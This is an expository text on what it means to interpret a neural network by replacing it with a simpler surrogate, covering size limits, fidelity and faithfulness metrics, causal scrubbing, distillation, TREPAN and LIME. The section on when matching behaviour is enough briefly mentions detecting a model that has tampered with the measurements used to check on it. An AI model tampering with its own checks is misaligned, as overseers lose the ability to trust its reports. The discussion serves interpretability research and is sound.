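For a network that sorts inputs into classes, E_f must assign every input to the same class as f. This is stricter than Goh's definition in one way, because it covers every input and not just overall accuracy. It is looser in another way, because δ can be as large as the researcher likes, so the approximations that Goh rejected are allowed.

Dong and colleagues count piecewise linear functions, which use a different straight-line formula in each region of inputs, as explainable. Networks whose units turn negative sums into zero are already piecewise linear. To interpret other networks, they replaced the smooth curve in each unit with a few straight segments. They tested this on a network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units that recognises clothing in small pictures. The original network, which used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, had an accuracy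 of 88.44%. Accuracy was 86.73% with two segments per unit, 88.13% with three and 88.51% with five.

The five-segment version performs as well as the original, but probably no one understands it better. It has the same 320 hidden units, and each can be on any of its five segments. That makes 5³²⁰ combinations, a number with 224 digits, too many for a person to check the straight-line formula for each. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by working out the formula only for inputs they look up, but their definition still needs a limit on size.

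### A general form

No single source gives a complete definition. The reconstruction below combines Goh's idea of replacement, Filan's small building blocks and the error that Dong and colleagues permit, and adds a size limit.

Let f be a network, D the inputs it has to handle, and E a class of explainable functions, such as short programs, formulas, rules and small decision trees. People understand f on D, to within ε and s, if they have a surrogate g that meets three conditions:

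1. g consists of k functions e₁, …, eₖ, connected together, and every one of them belongs to E.
2. P(f, D) − P(g, D) ≤ ε, where P measures performance and a higher P is better.
3. size(g) ≤ s, where the size covers all k functions and the connections between them.

If P is accuracy and ε is zero, this is close to Goh's definition. Replacing the second condition with |f(x) − g(x)| < δ for every x, and dropping the third, gives Dong and colleagues' definition. People must also have g, because a surrogate that nobody has found can't explain anything. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a small and accurate surrogate exists, but do not consider how hard it is to find one.

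The size limit keeps people from copying the weights. Without it, any network would pass the test, because each unit is a short formula, so the whole network already consists of members of E and matches itself perfectly. Sun and Toneva (2026) face the same problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal model whose output stays within an error η of the original's on a given task, and they acknowledge that the original is then always a "trivial interpretation" of itself. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, limits explanations to programs of at most k bits and proves that f qualifies as its own explanation once k reaches the length of the shortest program that computes f.

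The same limit usually excludes a lookup table, which lists an answer for every input. Each row is a clear rule, but a table for microgpt would need about 8 × 10²² rows for its full-length inputs alone. A table can pass when D is small, though. If the bank tested its surrogate on only 100 applications, the surrogate could simply list the 100 answers. D therefore has to contain inputs that the people who built g never saw. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly warns that a successful check on training samples does not guarantee success on other inputs.

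A second neural network could also replace the first, as a single function with k = 1. Sun and Toneva observe that any black box fits into a causal model whose one hidden variable holds the black box's output. The first condition rules out such a replacement if E contains no black-box functions. Filan wanted to exclude the similar trick of describing a 256-layer network as f₂(f₁(input)), where f₁ is the first 128 layers and f₂ is the rest.

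The performance condition excludes explanations that are simple but wrong. If half of all film reviews are positive, the rule "every review is positive" is easy to understand but only 50% accurate.

The conditions on parts and size need to be applied together. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* draws on a result that every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into small functions, each with only a few variables. The number of these functions is manageable in the mathematical sense but may be in the billions, so producing small, clear parts is not enough to show that anyone can understand the whole.

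### A network that computes the absolute value

The following network has one input, two hidden units and four weights:

f(x) = 0.99 · ReLU(1.01x) + 1.02 · ReLU(−0.98x)

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. If x is positive, the second term is zero and f(x) = 0.99 × 1.01 × x = 0.9999x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and f(x) = 1.02 × 0.98 × |x| = 0.9996|x|.

The natural surrogate is g(x) = |x|. It is off by 0.01 per cent for positive inputs and 0.04 per cent for negative ones. For x = −0.5, the network outputs 0.4998 and the surrogate outputs 0.5. The weights look arbitrary individually, but in each half of the network their product is very close to 1. Anyone who knows this can predict the network's output for any input without running it.

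We have to fix the other choices before we can tell whether |x| passes. Let D be the numbers from −1 to 1, and let the gap be the largest difference between the outputs of f and g. Let ε be 0.0005, let E contain absolute values and straight lines, and let s be one function. The gap is 0.0004, at x = −1, so |x| passes. It would also pass if the network's task were to compute absolute values and we compared accuracy instead, because |x| makes no errors.

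Other choices give other verdicts. In the table, abs(x) means |x|.

| Change | Surrogate | Largest gap | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | abs(x) | 0.0004 | Yes |
| ε falls to 0.0001 | 0.99975 · abs(x) | 0.00015 | No |
| ε falls to 0.0001, s rises to two functions | 0.99975 · abs(x) + 0.00015 · x | 0 | Yes |
| E contains only straight lines | A nearly flat line at 0.5 | About 0.5 | No |
| E contains only powers of x | About 280 powers added together | About 0.0005 | Only if s is about 280 |
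| D contains only positive numbers | x | 0.0001 | Yes |

The two-function surrogate is exactly equal to the network. Its extra term, 0.00015x, makes outputs slightly larger for positive inputs than for negative ones. This difference is an accident of training and can be ignored for most purposes. But if a larger system passed a number through this network 1,000 times in a row, the number would shrink by about 10%, and someone who had accepted |x| as the explanation would not know why.

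Powers of x approximate |x| poorly because |x| has a sharp corner at zero and every power of x is smooth. The best combination of powers up to xⁿ is off by about 0.28/n, so n has to reach about 560, and only the even powers help. The network is no more complicated than before, but describing it takes many more terms if the reader can use powers of x and not absolute value.

If E contained ReLU units and s allowed two of them, the network would count as its own explanation, which seems reasonable for a network with four weights. It already does under Dong and colleagues' definition, because it is piecewise linear.

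Bressan and colleagues found the same dependence on E in a more general setting. They approximate a yes-or-no classifier with a decision tree whose questions come from a chosen simple class, and they measure size by the tree's depth. One of their examples is a classifier for whether a point lies inside a ball, which in two dimensions is a circle. If the questions can only be about the point's height, no tree works for all data, however deep it is. If they can be about which side of any straight line the point is on, a tree can approximate the classifier as closely as desired, but it probably has to grow deeper as the data concentrate near the circle's edge. If no data fall within a fixed margin around the edge, a tree of limited depth makes no errors. A reader who accepts squared terms needs only the formula x² + y² ≤ 1.

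They proved that, for suitably simple classes of questions, only these three outcomes are possible. Either some accuracy cannot be reached, or every accuracy can be reached but no formula based on accuracy alone limits the depth, or one fixed depth is enough for every dataset and every accuracy. So the choice of E can decide whether a short explanation exists.

### What the definition gains and what it leaves undefined

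The general form gives the bank and its critic a way to test the bank's claim. The bank could publish forty rules about income, debts and late payments, and set ε at half a percentage point of accuracy. The critic could then run both the rules and the network on 10,000 applications that the bank hadn't used to write the rules. If the network predicted repayment correctly for 91% of applicants and the rules for 87%, the bank's claim would be false, however either side defined "interpretable".

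A stricter version would prevent anything in the network from being carried over into the bank unnoticed. One proposal, called *reverse engineering using interpretability*, is to describe what each part of a network does and then build a new model from the descriptions. If the descriptions are wrong or incomplete, the new model should perform worse.

One working surrogate proves that the network has an explanation of the chosen kind, but a failed search may only mean that people did not look hard enough. Rao measures the size of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and no general method can calculate that length. Rao also proves that any program shorter than the network's own shortest program must differ from the network on some input. If s is below that length, no surrogate within the limit can match the network on every input, which is one reason to allow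 some error.

How to measure that error is a matter of choice. Rao distinguishes the average error over typical inputs from the worst error on any input. For example, forty rules might match the network on 99.9% of applications but go wrong for every applicant over eighty. Their average error would be tiny, but their worst error would be serious. A regulator and a shareholder might reasonably care about different measures.

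*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every interpretability method involves choices of this sort: which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations to allow, and how to measure error. No choice is right for every purpose, and researchers can choose whatever favours their preferred explanation. They should therefore state their choices, so that readers can treat a convenient E as an assumption. Once the choices are fixed, finding the best surrogate is an objective problem, although several incompatible surrogates may fit equally well.

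The definition leaves E undefined. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes the aim of interpretable machine learning as finding the function f with the lowest error "such that f is 'interpretable' for h", where h is whoever has to understand it. It calls the formal conditions for this an open question. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, though not every user will understand it easily. For example, a statistician would include logarithms in E, but many loan applicants would not.

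Size cannot be used in place of E. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* likens interpretability to description length. Long descriptions are hard to follow, but short ones can be too. For example, a program that scrambles passwords may fit on a page, and a patient person can carry out its steps on paper, but nobody can look at a password and predict the result.

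Very capable networks may make this worse. According to Hubinger, Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer, and then harder again as they began to use concepts that were just as clear but alien to people. A surrogate built from such concepts could be short and exact but still contain nothing that a human would accept as a member of E. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, would like to see a language model rewritten as Python code that can talk. That code would also have to use concepts its readers could learn.

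To help decide which functions belong in E, researchers could apply Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task to each candidate and admit only functions whose outputs the intended readers can predict. They would still have to choose a passing score, but testing whether a loan officer understands one rule about late payments is much easier than testing whether the officer understands a network with 13,100 weights.

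## Does matching a network's accuracy mean matching the network?

Suppose the bank's forty rules and the network each predict repayment correctly for 90 of 100 applicants. They can still disagree about anywhere from 0 to 20 applicants, depending on how many of their mistakes they share. If they make the same ten mistakes, they never disagree. If they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 20, because one is right and the other wrong about each of those people.

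The difference matters to any applicant the network refused by mistake. If the rules don't make the same mistake, they approve that applicant, so they can't explain the refusal.

Besides equal accuracy, a surrogate can have fidelity (the same outputs as the network, mistakes included) or faithfulness (the same steps). Many researchers, however, use "faithful" for matching outputs alone. For example, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate g of a model h faithful if g(x) = h(x) for every input x in the domain of interest. This is the strictest possible standard of fidelity, but it doesn't require g to follow the same steps as h.

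Some successes in interpretability match only a network's accuracy. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports language models that are interpretable by design and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. They are separate models, not copies, so they don't explain the opaque ones.

High fidelity does not guarantee equal accuracy either. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear models, called surrogates, to the predictions of neural networks. It measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in a network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. Some surrogates had high fidelity but none of the network's advantage over simpler models, and several did substantially worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This can happen because a surrogate may reproduce, say, 95% of the variation but miss the 5% that made the network more accurate than simpler models.

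### How researchers measure a match

The simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs for which the network f and the surrogate g rank the same answer first:

agreement = (number of inputs where f and g have the same top answer) / (number of inputs)

If two models choose the same label for 47 of 50 photographs, their agreement is 94%. But accurate models often agree even when neither is a copy of the other. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and make unrelated mistakes, agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%.

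Top-1 agreement also ignores how confident the models are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If the network gives answer j the probability pⱼ and the surrogate gives it qⱼ, then

KL = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, the network continued "so long and thanks for" with "all", "the", "your" and "that" at probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A surrogate with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.16 and 0.09 has a KL divergence of about 0.003. Another with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has the same top answer but a divergence of about 1.38. If the next word really is "all", the second surrogate has a lower loss than the network, 0.03 against 0.82, although it is a very bad copy.

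Researchers who replace part of a language model often report the loss recovered. They compare the loss with the surrogate in place to the loss when they set the same part's output to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_surrogate) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the surrogate raises it to 2.5, and zero ablation raises it to 12.0. The surrogate recovers 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%, even though the model's perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 12.2. The score is high mainly because zero ablation makes the model worse than uniform guessing among 100,000 tokens. If fixing the part's output at its average raises the loss only to 3.0, the same surrogate recovers just 50% against that baseline.

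Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, criticise zero ablation for this reason and propose a different yardstick: how much training compute would produce an ordinary language model with the same loss? If C is the compute used to train the original, and a model of the same family needs only C′ to reach the surrogate's loss, the score is C′/C. Suppose a hundredth of the compute is enough to train a model with a loss of 2.5. Then the three scores for this one surrogate are:

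| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered from zero ablation | (12.0 − 2.5) / (12.0 − 2.0) | 95% |
| Loss recovered from mean ablation | (3.0 − 2.5) / (3.0 − 2.0) | 50% |
| Equivalent training compute | 0.01C / C | 1% |

In practice, measures of how well a substitute matches a network can differ widely. A substitute for the activations at one layer of GPT-4 scored 98.2% by the zero-ablation measure but 10% by equivalent compute, meaning that the altered model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both scores depend only on loss, so neither shows whether the altered model makes the same mistakes as the original.

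The choice of ablation matters just as much when researchers test a circuit, a small set of components that they think performs one task. The best-known example comes from GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model scores "Mary" above "John". The researchers who found the circuit replaced everything outside it with average activations, and 87% of the gap between the two scores remained. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, such as taking activations from a different prompt instead of the average, or cutting single connections instead of whole components. Some variants gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name first.

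Averaging can hide further mismatches. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% although it matches on neither prompt. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 300%, gives 175% instead. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

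They don't think any one ablation is always correct, because the choice of ablation partly determines which question the experiment answers. Every prompt in this experiment calls for a name, so average activations still carry the information that a name comes next, while zero ablation removes it. Researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next should use zeros, and those who only want to know how GPT-2 chooses between the names should use averages.

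### Copies that do not match

One way to bring a surrogate's outputs closer to the original network's is to train it on that network's outputs. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives. Stanton and colleagues tested how well this works when both networks have the same architecture, so the student could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights.

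Training one network to copy another worked on an easy task. Researchers trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, reaching about 85% accuracy, and then trained a student network to copy it on a much larger collection of images. With enough images, the two networks agreed on over 99% of test images.

Copying worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A student trained to copy a 56-layer network agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the training set. When they used the averaged probabilities of five such networks as the teacher, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. As a control, they trained other students to copy a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, which means that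 much of the agreement came from both models being accurate.

More capacity made little difference, and the problem also appeared with another architecture, with a larger image collection and with film reviews. To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues trained a student network to copy a 20-layer teacher of the same design. The two agreed on 77% of test images. On the images used for copying, they agreed on only 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share of the blend was a quarter or less, the student still reached a different solution. When it was three eighths, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student was therefore able to match the teacher, but training had failed to find the weights that would make it do so.

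A student can also become less accurate as it becomes a better copy. When a student with the same 56-layer design as its teacher was trained to copy it on a small dataset, the student was more accurate than the teacher. This advantage shrank as more data brought the student's answers closer to the teacher's. A perfect copy would have no advantage, because it would give the same answers as the teacher.

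*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison with varying amounts of data and partly revised the earlier conclusion. Students that agreed more with their teacher also gained more accuracy from distillation, especially on small datasets, but agreement never reached 100%. Fidelity and accuracy can therefore rise together, but both still need to be measured.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

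Even near-perfect agreement may hold only for the kind of input researchers tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers that learned to close brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the model has to produce "}" before ")". The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

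The researchers tested the models on three kinds of new sequence: familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types, unfamiliar arrangements, and deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on the familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on the unfamiliar ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

Then the researchers simplified the attention head that finds the matching bracket. An attention head compares lists of numbers to determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and they compressed these lists to a few dimensions, a common step when visualising what a head does. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions diverged considerably from those of the original, which still performed almost perfectly. Someone who studied only the simplified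 model would have wrongly concluded that the original generalises badly.

The compressed version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, which is often enough for familiar sequences. It lost finer distinctions that the original needs for new sequences.

Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. Attention heads normally spread their attention over several tokens, but the researchers forced this head to attend only to the highest-scoring one. The result matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so it would have led people to expect too much of the original network. Both simplifications passed the test on familiar inputs but gave conflicting predictions about new ones.

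Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models that completed computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The effect was largest for a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the program. When the next character belonged to a repeated name, simplifying this head preserved 75% of the original model's correct predictions in Java, but as few as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The difference was small for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no visible gap for Java code with deeper nesting.

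The models were small, and fitting the simplifications to a wider range of data might have narrowed the gaps. But the experiments changed only one head at a time. A surrogate for a whole network replaces far more, and its errors could add up.

### The same outputs by different steps

Two procedures can give the same output for every input and still work differently. For example, suppose the task is to add two numbers from 0 to 99 and keep the last two digits of the sum. One procedure is column addition. For 27 + 15, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. Another procedure uses a dial with 100 marks, numbered 0 to 99. Turning the dial from 0 by 27 marks and then by 15 more brings it to 42. The two procedures give the same answer for all 10,000 pairs, so no test of outputs on these pairs can tell them apart.

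Column addition and a dial produce different errors when they break. Column addition that loses the carry gets 45% of the pairs wrong, always by ten, while a dial that slips by one mark gets every answer wrong by one. Anyone who wants to repair a network, edit it or predict how it will fail needs to know which procedure it uses.

Real networks do use unexpected procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to add with wraparound, as on a dial. People might use column addition with carries, but the network used a Fourier transform, a wave-based method much closer to turning a dial. Column addition would match the network's outputs but not its steps, so it would have only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

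### Swapping activations to test the steps

To distinguish such procedures, researchers have to change something inside the network. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the explanation is right, they can use it to predict the resulting output.

Suppose someone thinks that a network uses column addition and that a certain group of units stores the carry. They run the network on 27 + 15, which has a carry of 1, but give those units the activations they had for 21 + 13, which has no carry. If the explanation is right, the network should output 32. If it still outputs 42, those units do not control the carry, but the network might still use column addition with the carry stored elsewhere.

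Causal abstraction makes this into a general standard. A person pairs each variable in the explanation with a part of the network and specifies a translation τ, which might turn one pattern of activations into "carry = 1". The explanation g is a valid causal abstraction of the network f if, for every intervention i,

τ(f after intervention i) = g after intervention τ(i)

For an explanation to be valid, changing the network and then translating the result into the explanation's terms must give the same values as translating the change first and then making it in the explanation. Testing this in full is difficult, so researchers usually perform many random swaps and measure the share in which the final outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 100% on the swaps tested does not prove that the explanation is valid, because the explanation could include intermediate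 steps that the network never performs, as long as they don't affect the output.

People must also decide which pairings to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong pairings may miss a structure that is really there. One answer is to let a computer search for the combination of activations that best fits a variable. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a search can create an illusion, in which a swap changes the output through a normally inactive pathway and so seems to reveal a mechanism that the network doesn't use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov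 and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Both sides would presumably agree that a successful swap is weaker evidence when researchers searched many places to find it.

Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that should change nothing if the explanation is correct. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. In the proposed explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant.

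On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's activations should be interchangeable because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so researchers may swap them. They may not swap B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes random swaps of every permitted kind at once. If the hypothesis leaves out something important, the swaps destroy it and the loss rises.

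Explanations that had looked convincing fell short on this test. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On the scoring scale, 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with randomly shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full, more specific version scored 72%. The standard simple explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow by several more routes.

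A high score can still mislead. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them the network detects. Scrubbing can also overrate an explanation that omits a part of the network that suppresses another part, because removing the suppression may improve performance on the inputs tested. A hypothesis in which every detail of the input matters at every step permits no swaps, so it trivially scores 100%, just as a network would if it were allowed to count as its own explanation.

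A low score is also hard to interpret. One of the researchers later admitted not knowing what the percentages meant, or whether an explanation with a middling score was nearly right or practically useless. Another participant in the discussion reported that explanations of toy networks for modular arithmetic did quite well on the same kind of test.

No such test can be exhaustive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats ordinary runs and interventions as queries to a network, and points out that researchers only see the results of finitely many queries.

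### When matching behaviour is enough

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, eventually concluded that faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models are out of reach, and that Redwood Research should never have tried to produce them. He now thinks that researchers who use a model's internals should judge their methods by results on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to check on it. Sharkey and colleagues are more optimistic about finding mechanisms, but their definition of understanding is also partly practical. It requires people to use their knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal, such as controlling it better.

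*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a common problem. Researchers can't examine the internals of closed commercial language models, so they would like to use open models to explain them. The paper separately measures how well one model stands in for another in its predictions, in which parts of the input matter, and in its internal mechanisms. Each measurement should fit a particular dataset and claim, and should need no more access to the closed model than the claim requires. Comparing outputs is enough for forecasting a closed model's answers, but a claim about its mechanism requires access to its internals.

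The bank's needs also depend on how it will use the rules. If it scraps the network and uses the forty rules for all future decisions, only their accuracy and fairness matter. To explain the network's past refusals, the bank needs rules that reproduce those refusals, including the mistaken ones. If a regulator asks whether the network used postal codes as a stand-in for ethnicity, matching outputs may not be enough, because rules based on income could give nearly the same decisions in a city where income and postal code are correlated.

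If the bank keeps the network and uses the rules only to forecast its decisions, it is enough for the rules to match the network's behaviour, as long as the applicants resemble those in the test. In a recession, many applicants would have debts and work histories unlike any in the bank's records, and the bank would have to test the rules against the network again.

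## Can a simple model trained to copy a network explain it?

The bank could have produced its forty rules by running the network on many applications, recording the outputs and having a computer fit rules to them. This is the oldest form of replacement. It requires running the network but not looking inside it, so it works even if the weights are secret.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

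In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described an algorithm called TREPAN, which turns a whole network into one decision tree. An ordinary tree-growing program learns from the correct answers in a dataset. TREPAN learns from the network's answers, including the wrong ones. For the bank's network, it would work like this:

1. Run the network on every past application, and use its answer as the label in place of whether the applicant really repaid.
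2. Start with a tree that has a single endpoint. At each later step, expand the endpoint with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of applications that arrive there and the fidelity is for those applications only. An endpoint with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 60% scores 0.04, so it comes before one with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95%, which scores 0.02.
3. Invent extra applications that fit all the earlier answers on the path to that endpoint, and label them with the network too. Low in an ordinary tree, only a few real examples remain to choose a question from. TREPAN always considered at least 1,000.
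4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates approvals from refusals, then try extending it to the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". One such question might be whether at least two of these are true: high debts, a late payment, less than a year in the current job.
5. Stop splitting an endpoint when the network almost certainly gives nearly all applications there the same answer. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

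Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. The table compares its trees with the networks and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, built directly from the data. The last column can be calculated from the other figures because each task has only two possible answers.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Share of network's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
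| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |

TREPAN's trees were small. For protein-coding DNA, they used 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. But how well TREPAN's trees explain the networks varies more than you would expect from their accuracy. On the promoter task, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, and it failed to reproduce most of the network's mistakes, so it would be a poor guide to why the network made them.

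TREPAN also chooses each value in a made-up application separately, based on how common that value is in the data. It could therefore generate an impossible applicant, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and fit the tree to the network's output for that applicant.

### Fitting a line around one input

A large network may be too complicated for any small tree to copy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) avoided this problem by explaining one output at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), assumes that even a complicated function may be nearly a straight line close to a single input.

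To explain how a model classified a film review, LIME deletes words at random to make many altered versions of the review and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model g, which gives each word a weight, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output for version z. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes versions count less the more they differ from the original review, where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the factor falls as D grows. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight, so that a person can read the result. For photographs, it greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

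A review of two words shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network gives "not great" a 0.10 probability of being positive, "great" 0.90, "not" 0.40 and an empty review 0.50. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.675 + 0.05 × (great) − 0.45 × (not)

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. According to this explanation, "great" hardly matters. In fact it matters a lot, but it lowers the probability when "not" is present and raises it otherwise, and the two effects almost cancel. If σ is so small that the empty review barely counts, the weight on "great" changes from 0.05 to about −0.30. The network is the same in both cases, and only a setting of the explanation method has changed.

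Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is far from linear even near the input, and suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the altered versions of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

LIME's explanations are rough, but they can still reveal flaws that a model's accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

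In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) described methods of this kind, which score the importance of each input, as the most influential approach in explainable AI. Critics had already documented many weaknesses. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. People can also manipulate such explanations to make a biased model look fair, which is called fairwashing.

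More recently, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) objected in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that deleting or blanking out words gives a model inputs unlike any in its training, so its response may be poor evidence of what those words normally do. Much of the research on explaining language models now examines their activations and weights instead. Fitting a simple model to a network's inputs and outputs is still useful when those are unavailable, or when a rough check is enough.

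### Using a network to train a better simple model

Some researchers copied networks in order to use the copies themselves. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) thought it wise to give up on working out what a network's hidden units do. They instead transferred what the network had learned to a model that reaches its answers in a different way that is easier to follow.

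At each branch, a soft decision tree multiplies the pixels of an image by a set of weights, called a filter, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of going right rather than left. Each endpoint holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree uses those at the endpoint the image is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton trained a tree with eight levels of branches to recognise handwritten digits, using a blend of the correct labels and a network's predictions. The network was 99.21% accurate and the tree was 96.76% accurate. A similar tree trained only on the correct labels reached at most 94.45%.

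The tree recovered about half of the difference, but it still made four times as many mistakes as the network. To explain one of its answers, a person follows a path of eight filters. Some are easy to read as pictures, such as one that separates 3 from 8 by measuring the ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. But each filter has 784 weights, one for every pixel, so a full explanation of one answer involves more than 6,000 numbers.

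Formulas can be much shorter. In symbolic regression, a computer searches combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and powers for a formula that is both short and accurate. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned to predict how particles move. They trained each network to pass only a few signals between particles, then fitted formulas to the part that computed the signals. The formulas matched known laws of force. In a simulation of dark matter, the method produced a new formula that worked better than the network on unfamiliar data.

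Cranmer and colleagues got these results partly by looking inside the network, which TREPAN never does. Theory suggests that looking inside helps with trees too. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that converts networks into decision trees faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. It does so by using the network's internal activations, which it assumes encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly.

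### Rudin's objection

Rudin, who reserves the word "interpretable" for models designed so that people can follow them, thinks that copying a network is the wrong way to explain it. Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." If a simple model matched the network on every input, nobody would need the network. If it differs on some inputs, it describes the network incorrectly there. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

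The first half of this argument is no objection to the replacement test, under which making the network unnecessary is a success. The second half applies to nearly every surrogate in use, but a bank that has both models can run them on the same application and withhold the explanation if their answers differ. Only someone without access to the network, such as the applicant, gets no warning that the models disagree.

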